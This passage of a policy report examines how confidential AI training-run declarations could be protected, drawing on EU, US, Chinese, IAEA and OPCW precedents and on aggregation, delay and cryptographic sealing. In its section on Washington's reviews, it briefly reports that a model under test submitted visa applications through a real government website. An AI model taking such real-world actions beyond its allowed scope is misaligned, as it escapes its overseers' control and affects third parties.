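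EU law looks weakest in punishing leaks. A developer that withholds information can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no equivalent penalty for an official who leaks it. EU officials have a treaty duty of professional secrecy, which expressly covers companies' costs and continues after they leave the job, but the usual sanction for breaching it is disciplinary. National officials are subject to their own countries' laws.

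A company can also sue the Commission for damages. Stanley Adams sued after the Commission gave his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, documents that helped identify him as the person who had informed on it. In 1985 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to compensate him for half the harm he suffered. A developer would probably find its losses harder to prove, because it would have to show what a competitor did with the leaked information.

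### The public summary of training data

The EU also requires companies to publish a summary of a model's training data by the time they release it. The official template uses deliberately broad ranges for quantities. For text, a company ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The imaginary company's 30 trillion tokens would go in the top box, as would 15 trillion or 60 trillion. Even a competitor who knew the training compute couldn't usefully estimate the model's size from that box.

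The template requires more disclosure about sources. A large company has to list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. That is close to what xAI fears California will demand under AB 2013. For licensed data, however, a company has to disclose only that it has licensing deals and what kinds of content they cover, not the publishers' names.

This distinction makes sense if the aim is to help people whose work a developer took without asking. A newspaper can check the list for its own domain, while a publisher with a licensing deal already knows about the deal. The list also gives competitors websites to scrape, but they have probably scraped the biggest ones already, and a small, unusually useful site might not be in the top 10%.

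### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. As the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, these developers must publish a report on each new model before deploying it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to give notice of a training run or to report its compute or dates.

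Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, which makes it riskier to use "trade secret" as an excuse, because the state might later ask for it.

The more sensitive reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A summary could reveal that a company has a powerful unannounced model, and competitors might value knowing that more than knowing the training compute of a model already on sale. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 15 days, or within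 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 exempts all these reports from California's public-records law, and the office must let only staff who need to know see the summaries on internal use. It may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must publish an annual report on incidents using only anonymised totals. Because there are so few developers of this size, readers may still be able to guess which ones the totals refer to.

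Under SB 53, companies can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, but officials face no fine for leaking. Leaks are also harder to prevent because regulators and developers both recruit from the small pool of people who understand these reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, names about 20 writers and advisers. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and another OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence that anyone leaked anything.

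According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Like SB 53, it regulates how companies manage risk and doesn't require advance notice of a training run.

### Filings in China

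China's 2022 rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching one, a company must file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment of risks, with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the company's name and a short description of the algorithm in a register, but keeps the assessment private.

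Rules on generative AI followed in 2023. They require a security assessment for services of this kind and let officials demand that companies explain where a model's training data came from, how much there was and how people labelled it. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential, but the rules leave punishment for breaches to other laws.

Neither set of rules lists training compute or training dates as required information, although officials can ask for more. The filing requirements apply to public services, so a company could train a model for months before having to file. A foreign government could therefore learn from the public register which AI services exist in China, but very little about the training runs behind them.

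### Washington's new reviews

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary review of new models. A developer can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify using classified tests of their cyber capabilities, rather than a compute threshold.

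Anyone who uses the access must follow "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats, but the order leaves the details to the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. Like Sastry and colleagues, it warns that the government's files could become a target.

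Confidentiality keeps a company's information from outsiders but doesn't stop the government from acting against the company. According to Mondaq, Anthropic showed the government its Fable 5 model before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. On 12 June, within days of the release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model, citing reports that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic disabled the model worldwide because it couldn't limit its use to US citizens. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Given the reason it cited, there is no sign that the department used anything Anthropic had shared in confidence, but a developer deciding how much to volunteer would notice that cooperation hadn't protected Anthropic from the controls.

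Accident reporting is less voluntary, though no federal law specifically requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. A White House task force then declared that companies must disclose and fix such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties.

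*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including those during training. A report of a training incident would reveal that a run was under way, even though no American law requires the company to declare it. Until the new process has its own confidentiality rules, companies must rely mainly on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act.

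A bill in the House of Representatives would require AI developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, and could share reports with intelligence agencies and the police. The bill includes protections for sensitive information, but sharing reports this widely would make a leak more likely and harder to trace.

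The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to go further and make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. That would bring the federal government closer to asking companies about work in progress again.

### When hackers reach the regulator

Secrecy laws can deter officials, but a $10,000 fine is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. The closest precedent for the theft of an AI declaration may be the intrusion into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that American chemical plants used to tell the government which dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the system, is now one of the agencies responsible for reviewing AI models before release.

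Hackers had access to the system for several days in January 2024 through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, and the data was encrypted. But it couldn't rule out that they had seen plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, and in June it warned the companies. Congress had let the programme's legal authority to require these reports lapse in July 2023, but the files were still there six months later. The AI reports of 2024 are in a similar position if BIS has kept them.

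In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stole earnings announcements that weren't yet public. Traders used them to make at least $4.1 million, according to the commission, which didn't learn until 2017 that the breach might have led to illegal trading. Traders might also profit from knowing the declared completion date of an important model, especially if the developer were publicly traded.

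The European Medicines Agency disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid vaccine. Some of the files appeared online the next month, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole a training-run declaration could also alter it before leaking it, for example by inflating the compute figure to make a rival government think it was falling behind. The developer could prove that the leaked figure was false only by publishing the real one.

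In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers attacked BIS's computers so severely that the agency had to replace hundreds of them and cut most staff off from the internet for over a month. Officials said they had no evidence that data was stolen.

These cases show that even agencies with cybersecurity expertise and strict secrecy laws can lose secrets. They don't show how often regulators do, because secure databases and undetected thefts don't make the news. The EU's duty to delete would have helped at CISA, where the files were no longer needed, but not at EDGAR or the medicines agency, where hackers took documents that officials were still using.

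## How well have international bodies kept declared secrets?

An international body has to keep declarations from outsiders, as a national regulator does, but it also has to decide what to tell its own members, who may be each other's enemies. Two such bodies have decades of experience with this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons, keeps a country's declarations from other countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, shares each member's declarations with the others.

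### Nuclear declarations

Most countries without nuclear weapons have an agreement with the IAEA based on a model from the early 1970s, known as INFCIRC/153. They declare their nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it. The IAEA may ask only for what it needs. It may not publish what it learns, and may share it only with staff who need it for their work and with its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. It may publish summaries of the material it is safeguarding if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

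A country can also keep its most sensitive designs at home, as long as inspectors can go back and read them there. Those designs then can't be stolen from the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a second agreement, INFCIRC/540, under which countries declare all their work on the nuclear fuel cycle and give the agency broader rights of access. Broader access puts more secrets at risk, so INFCIRC/540 also allows *managed access*. A country may, for example, cover equipment or switch off computer screens to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful for building a bomb. Inspectors must still see enough to give credible assurance that nobody is hiding nuclear material there. The European version, *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards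 Agreement* (Centre for International Law, 1998), commits the agency to keeping the frequency and intensity of its checks to the minimum needed to be effective.

IAEA staff have a personal duty of confidentiality. Under older IAEA rules, they may reveal an industrial secret only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised.

The IAEA's confidentiality rules protect a country best when nobody suspects it of anything. If inspectors find a problem, the Board of Governors needs details to judge it, so dozens of diplomats see them. The IAEA marks its reports on Iran as restricted, but news agencies usually quote them within hours of Board members receiving them.

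### A chemical plant's declaration

Suppose an American company makes several tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The company must report the plant's owner, address and capacity, how much it made in the past year, and how much it expects to make in the coming year. It sends these reports to BIS, the bureau that proposed to collect quarterly reports on training runs. BIS passes the chemical reports to the State Department, which is the US *national authority*, the office that each country must set up to deal with the OPCW.

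An American diplomat then takes the declaration to The Hague. Under the OPCW's (2008) handbook for national authorities, the diplomat makes an appointment and hands over the document in room B.12 of the headquarters. Two staff members check the diplomat's identity card, and the diplomat gets a signed receipt. In the handbook, the OPCW asks governments not to send classified material by email, post, courier or fax. It has since added an encrypted electronic channel, but even the 2008 procedure was more careful than using email, as BIS proposed in 2024.

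The American government chooses which of three classification levels to give the declaration. Under the policy that the OPCW (2017) last revised, the levels depend on how much damage a leak could do. Leaking "Restricted" information would harm someone's interests, leaking "Protected" information could cause substantial damage, and leaking "Highly Protected" information would cause serious damage. General information about production costs would usually be Protected, and a list of customers with how much each one bought would be Highly Protected. The classification never expires unless the government sets a time limit.

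The classification determines how people must store and handle the declaration. It doesn't determine who may read it:

| Reader | What they can read about the plant |
|---|---|
| The American government | Everything the company reports |
| OPCW staff | Files they need for their work |
| OPCW inspectors on a visit | Records they need for the inspection, the most sensitive of which usually stay at the plant |
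| Other member states | The declaration, within the treaty's detailed rules, whatever its classification |
| Competitors and the public | Nothing, unless the American government agrees |

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation routinely gives member states the declarations they need to check that others are complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, including Russia, China and Iran. Each must protect what it receives according to its classification, and explain how it does so if asked. But the OPCW can't supervise how 193 governments handle the documents.

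Companies can accept this because the declaration contains little that a competitor could copy. An address and a tonnage don't show how to run the process. Inspectors may learn more, so the OPCW has unusually detailed rules for visits. Inspectors mustn't record anything irrelevant to the convention that they happen to see. The host can ask them to change their clothes, leave personal belongings outside and even leave equipment behind at the plant, because traces of a chemical could reveal what the company makes. Government escorts accompany them, and India's National Authority CWC assigns these escorts to clear up ambiguities during the inspection.

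### When someone breaks the rules

OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a general duty of silence continues after that. A government gets 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to read confidential information about its territory. If a government alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate. The OPCW can discipline current staff, and it can censure former staff, bar them from working there again or take away financial benefits. In serious cases, the Director-General can lift an employee's legal immunity so that a national court can try them.

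None of this compensates the company. The OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, and a company can't take a dispute to its Confidentiality Commission, although the company's government can. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions, and tries mediation first. Its recommendations aren't binding unless two governments in a dispute agree to arbitration. The commission still meets every year, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), but no well-known dispute has gone through it.

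The United States partly filled this gap through its own law. Since 1998, American companies have been able to sue their own government over wrongs committed by OPCW inspectors. American officials who wilfully leak confidential business information obtained under the convention face up to five years in prison, compared with one year for leaking a BIS survey. An AI developer might reasonably ask its government for similar guarantees before any of its plans went abroad.

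### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the agency's *Agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of failing to protect information it obtained under that agreement and later ones.

The leak most relevant to training runs happened in July 2016, when the Associated Press published details of Iran's long-term plan for enriching uranium. Iran had given the plan to the IAEA in confidence as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the plan, Iran would start replacing its centrifuges with more efficient ones in January 2027. Iran complained that the agency should have kept the plan secret, but the Associated Press said it got the document from a diplomat, which suggests that the leak came from a member government rather than the agency's staff. An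 AI agency could face the same problem, because secrecy agreements with its employees would not bind diplomats.

Iran's more serious accusation is that information from inspections helped assassins. After a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012, Iran told the UN Security Council that the killers might have used IAEA interviews with its scientists. It also blamed the UN's public sanctions lists. A 2007 list had named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom attackers killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, whom they wounded in 2010. The attackers could have learned these two names from the list, though the agency may have leaked others.

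In June 2025 Iranian media published documents that they said Iranian intelligence had taken from Israel. They claimed the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed, and that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had worked closely with Israeli officials. Israel began bombing Iran the next day and killed several more nuclear scientists. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July.

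The timing made the accusation more powerful but added no evidence for it. The accusation rests on documents that Iran chose to release and that outsiders couldn't trace to their source. Israel also had other ways of finding scientists. In 2018 its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The accusation remains unproven, although it's hard to see how the agency could disprove it.

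There is better evidence of leaks in the opposite direction, from the agency to the state it inspects. The IAEA said in a May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years earlier. In 2022 Israel had released what it said were copies of some of these documents, with notes by Iranian officials. A government that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers before they arrive. An AI agency would therefore have to protect its own questions and doubts as well as the declarations it received.

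### The car outside the OPCW

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The boot of their rented car contained an antenna and other equipment for intercepting passwords from the organisation's Wi-Fi. The officers had diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands expelled them. Russia later called their trip routine. At the time, the OPCW was working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and on an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where the OPCW has a partner laboratory.

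The Dutch said they stopped the Russian operation before it succeeded. Even if it had succeeded, it might not have exposed declarations about chemical plants, because the OPCW keeps those on a separate network with no internet connection. But it might have exposed staff emails, which could contain much of the same information. As an OPCW member, Russia was entitled to receive other countries' declarations, so it had little reason to steal them and more reason to want the investigators' private discussions.

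In 2019 someone leaked internal OPCW documents from the Douma investigation, including an engineering assessment that disagreed with the official report. An inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters called them whistleblowers who had exposed suppressed doubts, while the organisation's leadership said they were former employees who wouldn't accept that the evidence didn't support their views. An AI agency could face the same problem if an employee believed it was ignoring a dangerous training run. Secrecy rules would deter honest employees like this as well as malicious leakers.

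These cases all come from investigations that powerful governments cared about, and none involves a competitor obtaining an ordinary plant's production figures. The rules may protect routine declarations well, or few people may want to steal them. Such leaks may also have gone unnoticed, since a company that loses a customer to a better-informed competitor seldom finds out how the competitor got its information.

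### Why chemical companies agreed and biotechnology companies didn't

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government couldn't support the draft. He argued that it wouldn't catch countries that cheated, would weaken export controls, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The delegations never agreed on a protocol.

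The problem existed even though the drafters had written secrecy rules that borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty. For example, they gave the new organisation's Director-General primary responsibility for protecting confidential information, and allowed governments to take whatever measures they considered necessary to protect it. The American chemical industry had been satisfied with very similar language in the chemical treaty, which it lobbied the Senate to approve in April 1997.

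One difference was industry's role. Chemical companies had advised negotiators for years and let them hold trial inspections at working plants, so they knew what a visit would involve. They also had a financial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that staying out would lose American companies about $600 million a year in sales. Biotechnology and drug companies would have lost nothing comparable without a protocol.

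Drug companies also had more to lose from a visit, because a few cells of a valuable microbe could give a competitor the product of years of research. The main American drug industry association would accept inspections when there was evidence of cheating, but opposed routine visits to companies that nobody suspected.

It isn't clear how much this mattered to the American decision. Mahley's complaint that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats would have been just as strong if every company's secrets had been safe. The government also had its own secrets. Six weeks after his speech, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been doing secret biological defence research, which included building a model germ bomb. Inspections could have exposed that work, so it was convenient for the government to mention companies' secrets alongside its own.

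Frontier AI developers look more like biotechnology companies than makers of industrial chemicals, because research is a large part of their costs and someone who copies the model weights gets the finished product. But a declaration of FLOP and dates is much closer to a chemical plant's tonnage than to a sample of a biotechnology company's microbes. Developers might therefore accept a limited declaration and still refuse visits.

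### What an AI agency would keep to itself

A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The imaginary company's run is 500 times larger than that limit, so the treaty would forbid it. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before the runs began, and include all the training code and an estimate of the compute. The agency's staff could examine the data under supervision, with a log of who had looked at it, and could ask for copies of the model during and after training.

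The agency would share nothing about declared runs unless it found that one violated the treaty, in which case it would give every member enough information to judge for itself. This is stricter than the IAEA's rule, which allows summaries, as well as reports to the Board about countries that are complying. Taken literally, the clause would prevent the agency from telling American officials how many runs China had declared that year. They would have to take the agency's silence as a sign that China was complying, which they might not do if they doubted the agency's competence or thought China had influence over it.

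The exception creates a different problem, because proving that a run broke the rules might require showing members some of the training code. This code would be unusually valuable, since better training methods are one of the few ways to get ahead when everybody has the same limit on compute. A government that had broken the limit by accident would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The treaty would still require it to report the run, but this requirement might be easier to obey if members agreed in advance on what evidence they would see.

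The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which the agency would hold less information. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notice before granting access. The chip provider already knows when a customer wants many chips, but it would now also know what they were for. If the provider is Google, which trains its own models, it would be learning about a competitor's plans.

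*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under one of them, AI developers would send a central body a confidential list of all the hardware at a data centre, as countries send the IAEA itemised lists of nuclear material. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no such body exists. The list would be useful because it could be compared with other evidence. The IAEA checks countries' declarations against inspectors' measurements and information from satellites, journals and newspapers, and it can do this without releasing the declarations to other countries.

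### What national institutes could share

The nearest thing to an international AI agency is a network of national institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union but not China. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the British and American institutes know into three groups.

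They should share some things by default, such as testing standards, software for running tests and definitions of an AI incident. They should decide case by case whether to share others, including forecasts of future models' capabilities, detailed testing methods, and test results from models that have since gone on sale. By default they shouldn't tell the network about test results from unreleased models, cyber incidents at developers, or proprietary information such as weights and training methods, though they might tell a trusted ally.

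Thurnherr doesn't classify training-run declarations. A model's expected capability would presumably fall into the middle group, while its exact compute and completion date look more like the proprietary information in the last group. If so, the institutes would share almost nothing from Belfield's list except how they test models, which wouldn't tell one government much about what another country's developers were planning.

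The institutes have reason to be cautious because companies show them models voluntarily and could stop if their information reached a competitor through a foreign institute. Thurnherr adds that this would matter less if governments could demand the information. The OPCW can share declarations widely partly because its members have to make them and companies can't withdraw.

### Do the nuclear and chemical precedents fit AI?

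The OPCW tries to store information in a form that doesn't identify the plant it came from. This can help when thousands of plants make declarations, but it would hardly help with frontier AI, because BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report in 2024. Someone who found an unlabelled declaration for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could probably guess the developer from the size and date alone.

Having few declarers would make their secrets easier to protect. An agency that received a few dozen declarations a year could handle each one individually and let only a short list of people read it. It could also leave the code and data at the developer's site, as the IAEA does with sensitive designs. Both would be harder for a large inspectorate processing thousands of files.

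An AI agency also wouldn't need to keep secrets for as long as its predecessors, because AI secrets lose their value sooner than most nuclear or chemical ones. The OPCW classifies information forever by default, which would be excessive for a training run's completion date, since that is useless to competitors once the model ships. Its five-year secrecy agreements would outlast the value of most of what a former employee knew about particular runs, though perhaps not of what they knew about training methods.

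An AI agency would have less time than the OPCW to react to a leak. Suppose a company starts a 100-day training run on 1 March and someone leaks its declaration two weeks later. If the agency followed the OPCW's procedure and opened an investigation at once, its first progress report would be due in mid-June, after the run had ended on 9 June. Competitors would by then have had about three months to change their plans, and disciplining the culprit wouldn't undo that. The agency would therefore have to put most of its effort into preventing leaks during the run, when the information was most valuable.

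The OPCW's good record with industrial declarations offers limited reassurance for AI, because it comes largely from plants that no foreign intelligence service cares about. A declaration of the largest training run in the United States or China would immediately interest every major intelligence service, much as Iran's file at the IAEA does. If an AI agency copied the OPCW's practice of sending declarations to all its members, it would give them to the governments most likely to exploit them.

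## Can declarations be aggregated, delayed or sealed and still be useful?

An agency that collects declarations could limit what members see, and when, by publishing only totals or ranges, holding each declaration back for some months, or collecting sealed versions that even its own staff can't read.

### Totals

*Aggregated disclosure* replaces individual declarations with a total. Suppose the United States and China each tell an agency how much compute their large training runs used in a year, and the agency publishes only the sum, 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A third country learns only that neither used more than that. But the American government knows that its own companies used 7 × 10²⁶, so it can subtract to get exactly 5 × 10²⁶ for China. China can calculate the American figure the same way, so publishing only the total hides each country's figure from everyone except its main rival.

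Totals can protect companies better than countries, because there are more companies. Suppose five companies used 20 units of compute in total, where a unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. If each used 4, any one of them learns only that the other four used 16 between them. But if the largest used 17, the next 2, and the rest 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the company that used 2 can tell that the largest used no more than 18, which is within 6% of the actual figure. If any four of the five share their figures, they can calculate the fifth's exactly.

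Statistical offices have rules for this, since they often publish totals for industries with few firms. Under a *minimum-count rule*, they publish a total only if enough firms contribute to it. The minimum is often three, because if there were only two firms, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Under a *dominance rule*, they withhold a total if one or two firms account for too much of it. In one version, they withhold it if the second-largest firm could use it to estimate the largest firm's figure to within, say, 10%. The five equal companies would pass both rules, while the group with one company at 17 units would fail the dominance rule. A total for the United States and China would fail a minimum count of three.

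An agency also has to consider whether readers could work out a withheld figure from the totals it publishes. If it withheld China's figure but published one total for the world and another for every country except China, readers could get China's figure by subtracting one from the other.

The same thing can happen over time. Suppose an agency publishes the combined size of all large runs in progress at the end of each month. The imaginary company starts its 100-day run on 1 March. The total rises from 15 units at the end of February to 20 at the end of March, stays there through May, and returns to 15 by the end of June. If nothing else changed, readers know that somebody started a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March and finished it in June, and few companies could have done that. Annual totals would hide much more, because many runs start and finish each year. But with so few developers, even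 annual figures, such as California's incident totals under SB 53, can reveal something.

Totals are good enough for following the growth of AI training or planning power stations, but they are little help in checking whether anyone broke a limit. A total of 20 units could mean four runs of 5 units each, or one run of 17 and some small ones. If the limit were 10 units per run, only the second case would include a violation. A total can rule out a violation only if it is itself below the limit.

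### Ranges

Ranges work even with a single declarer. Suppose an outsider knows that the imaginary run took 100 days but, like the EU's national authorities, has only the order of magnitude of its compute. At 40% utilisation, the outsider could conclude only that it used between 29,000 and 289,000 chips. Uncertainty about utilisation and dates makes the estimate wider still:

| What the outsider knows | Chips, at 30–50% utilisation |
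|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 116,000 to 193,000 |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days | 23,000 to 386,000 |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in three to six months | 13,000 to 420,000 |

Other evidence can reveal some of what the declaration withholds. If satellite images and sales records suggested that the company had only 150,000 chips, the run couldn't have used much more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

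The timing of a declaration can also reveal an exact figure, even if the declaration gives only a range. Suppose the company has to tell the agency as soon as its run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, and this happens after 20 days. Anyone who knows the start date can then calculate that the run uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and can work out the total once they know the end date. The company could avoid this by declaring at the start the range it expects for the whole run and never updating it.

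A range can be as good as an exact figure for enforcing a limit, provided the limit is at the edge of a range. For example, a true statement that a run took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP proves that it complied with a limit of 10²⁷, but doesn't show whether it complied with a limit of 3 × 10²⁶.

Tenfold ranges for run size are too wide to show whether a rival is speeding up. The largest runs have recently grown tenfold about every 17 months, so a country could stay in the same range for more than a year while its largest run became several times bigger.

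### Delay

*Delayed disclosure* releases the full declaration after a fixed period or a particular event. The right delay depends partly on how quickly others catch up. One guide is the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability.

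How far open-weight models lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months. Its *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Individual models can also keep their lead longer than average. GPT-5 scored 150 on the general index in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 eight months later, in April 2026. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the comparison is rough.

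Suppose the imaginary company's model goes on sale on 1 August, and the delay runs from the start of training on 1 March:

| Delay | Release of the declaration | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 June | Training has eight days left, and the launch is two months away |
| 6 months | 1 September | The model has been on sale for a month; on average, open-weight models match it in December |
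| 12 months | 1 March | Open-weight models have probably matched it overall, and may just be matching it in cyber capabilities |

If declarations were published after three months, competitors would still learn of the launch in advance. A six-month delay would be enough to protect the dates. Twelve months might be better for the compute and expected capability, since these reveal the company's efficiency. An exclusive data deal could stay sensitive for even longer, so it makes sense to release different items at different times. The time open-weight models take to catch up is only a guide to setting these delays, because a closed competitor may be closer behind, and a competitor can match a model's performance without knowing how its developer trained it.

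Delayed declarations are least useful for stopping a run that breaks an agreement. If the limit were 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the imaginary run would pass it on 30 April. With a three-month delay, the other side would find out on 1 June, when the run was 92% complete. With a six-month delay, it would find out after the model had gone on sale. It could still impose a penalty, and the prospect of one might deter some violations. However, slow detection may itself affect how hard rivals race.

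If the delay is a fixed period from the start of training, a run that takes longer than the delay would become public before it finishes. If the delay ends at launch, a company could keep a powerful model for internal use and the run would never become public. An agency could avoid both problems by releasing the declaration at launch or, say, 18 months after training ends, whichever came first.

Somebody still has to store the declaration during the delay. A thief who breaks into the agency then gets the same dates and compute figures as if there were no delay. A sealed declaration reduces this risk because the agency doesn't need a readable copy.

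### Sealing a declaration

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a company fix the contents of its declaration now and reveal them later. It usually relies on a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. The company runs its declaration through the hash function and gives the code to the agency. When it reveals the text, anyone can run the function again to check whether the code matches. Changing even one digit of the text gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code or find two texts with the same code.

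A reader can guess the contents of a sealed declaration by trying every possibility. Suppose the declaration contains only the compute, to two significant figures, and the start date. There are 90 possible leading values, from 1.0 to 9.9. With four plausible exponents and 365 dates, that makes 131,400 possible declarations. A laptop that tests a million guesses a second would try them all in about an eighth of a second. Adding an end date up to 180 days after the start raises the number to about 24 million, which would take about 24 seconds.

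The solution is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so someone who guesses the text can't check the guess without also guessing the number. The company keeps the number secret until it reveals it with the text. If it loses the number, it can't prove what it declared.

Sealing shows that the company hasn't changed its declaration, but not that the declaration was true. A company could also seal two contradictory declarations and later open whichever suited it better. To prevent this, an agency could accept only one code from each company per month and require each code to incorporate the one before it, so nobody could replace an old code without breaking the sequence. The company could still refuse to open a seal, so refusing has to carry a penalty.

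If companies had to submit a sealed declaration only when starting a large run, anyone who saw a new code on 1 March would know that a run had begun, even without being able to read the declaration. To avoid revealing this, companies would have to submit a code every month, including months when the sealed text was "nothing to declare".

### A sealed map of North Korea

Arms-control researchers have developed this idea further. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed it as a way to persuade states to declare their warheads early. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied it to North Korea's nuclear sites and stocks. The United States wanted a complete declaration before the two sides had built any trust, but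 North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if the talks failed.

In their scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at once but open it one site at a time, using a *Merkle tree*, which combines many codes into one. With four sites, it would hash each site's record, then hash the codes for Sites 1 and 2 together and the codes for Sites 3 and 4 together. It would hash those two results into a final code and publish only that. It could later prove that Site 4 was in the declaration, without revealing the other sites' records, by disclosing Site 4's record, the code for Site 3 and the combined code for Sites 1 and 2.

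The full tree would cover a grid of 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next, although North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites. Every point would have its own entry, and most entries would record that nothing was there. The United States could test whether the declaration was complete by naming the coordinates of a suspected site that North Korea hadn't revealed and asking it to open that entry. If the entry listed the site, inspectors could visit later. If it didn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection, so leaving a site out would be risky from the beginning.

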